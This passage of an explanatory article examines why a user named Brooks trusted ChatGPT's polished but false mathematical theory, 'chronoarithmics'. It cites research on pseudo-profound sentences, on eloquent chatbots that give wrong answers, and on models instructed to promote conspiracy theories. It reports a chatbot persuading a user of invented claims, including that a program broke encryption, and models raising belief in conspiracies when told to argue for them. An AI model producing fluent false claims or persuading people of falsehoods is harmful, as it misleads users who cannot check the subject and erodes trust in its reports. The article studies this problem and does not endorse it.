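Brooks could not judge the mathematics himself, and he had good reason to trust ChatGPT. He had used it for years for recipes and advice, and felt it was always right. Tao pointed out that chatbots' long, polished replies, often in numbered lists, look rigorous. Psychologists and communication researchers have tested parts of this explanation.

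#### Random sentences that sound profound

Some people find meaning in text that has none. In *On the Reception and Detection of Pseudo-Profound Bullshit* (2015), Gordon Pennycook and colleagues asked about 280 students at the University of Waterloo to rate ten sentences from 1 (not at all profound) to 5 (very profound). Websites had made the sentences, such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena", by randomly combining buzzwords. The average rating was 2.6, and about 27% of the students gave an average of 3 or more.

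Students who gave higher ratings tended to do worse on tests of verbal ability and reflective thinking, and to have stronger religious and paranormal beliefs. The correlations were around 0.3, so each trait accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in ratings. Later studies in the same paper added real motivational quotations. The results suggested that people who resist impressive but vague sentences are better at noticing the vagueness, and are not just sceptical of everything.

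Vagueness may be harder to notice in technobabble. Readers who can't make sense of a random sentence like "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" may blame the sentence, but they may blame their own lack of training if they can't follow a page about chronoarithmics, because real mathematics is hard to follow too. The random sentences also came with no context, whereas a model can generate text that explains, rephrases and defends its claims.

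#### Fluent but wrong answers

Knowing a subject doesn't always keep readers from being swayed by eloquence. In a 2026 experiment at Radboud University, participants who had passed a quiz about *The Lord of the Rings* rated an eloquent chatbot that gave wrong information about it as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers, according to the university.

The two chatbots differed in both style and accuracy, so equal ratings don't necessarily mean that readers missed the errors. They may have noticed some and still given the eloquent chatbot credit for its style. Comparing chatbots that differ only in style or only in accuracy would separate the two effects. But these readers knew the subject, and the answers contained facts they could have checked. Someone reading technobabble in an unfamiliar field usually has neither advantage.

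McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes a study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which a more conversational chatbot weakened people's usual doubts about machines, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". Access to a verification website made people more sceptical. Such a site could help readers check an invented fact, but it would have little information about a theory that exists only in one conversation.

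#### Persuasion and correction

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that the researchers had told to argue for or against it. The models could substantially raise or lower average belief, with no consistent advantage for the truth. Participants also rated the model as more informative and collaborative when it argued for the conspiracy.

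Large changes in belief were more common when the model argued against a conspiracy than when it argued for one, and later corrections reversed the effect of arguing for one. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them.

The models in these experiments were told to persuade, but nobody told ChatGPT to convince Brooks of anything false. An instruction to be accurate might also help less with a theory like chronoarithmics, because many of its statements are too vague to be false. It would be more useful for claims that were clearly true or false, such as the claim that the program had broken the encryption.
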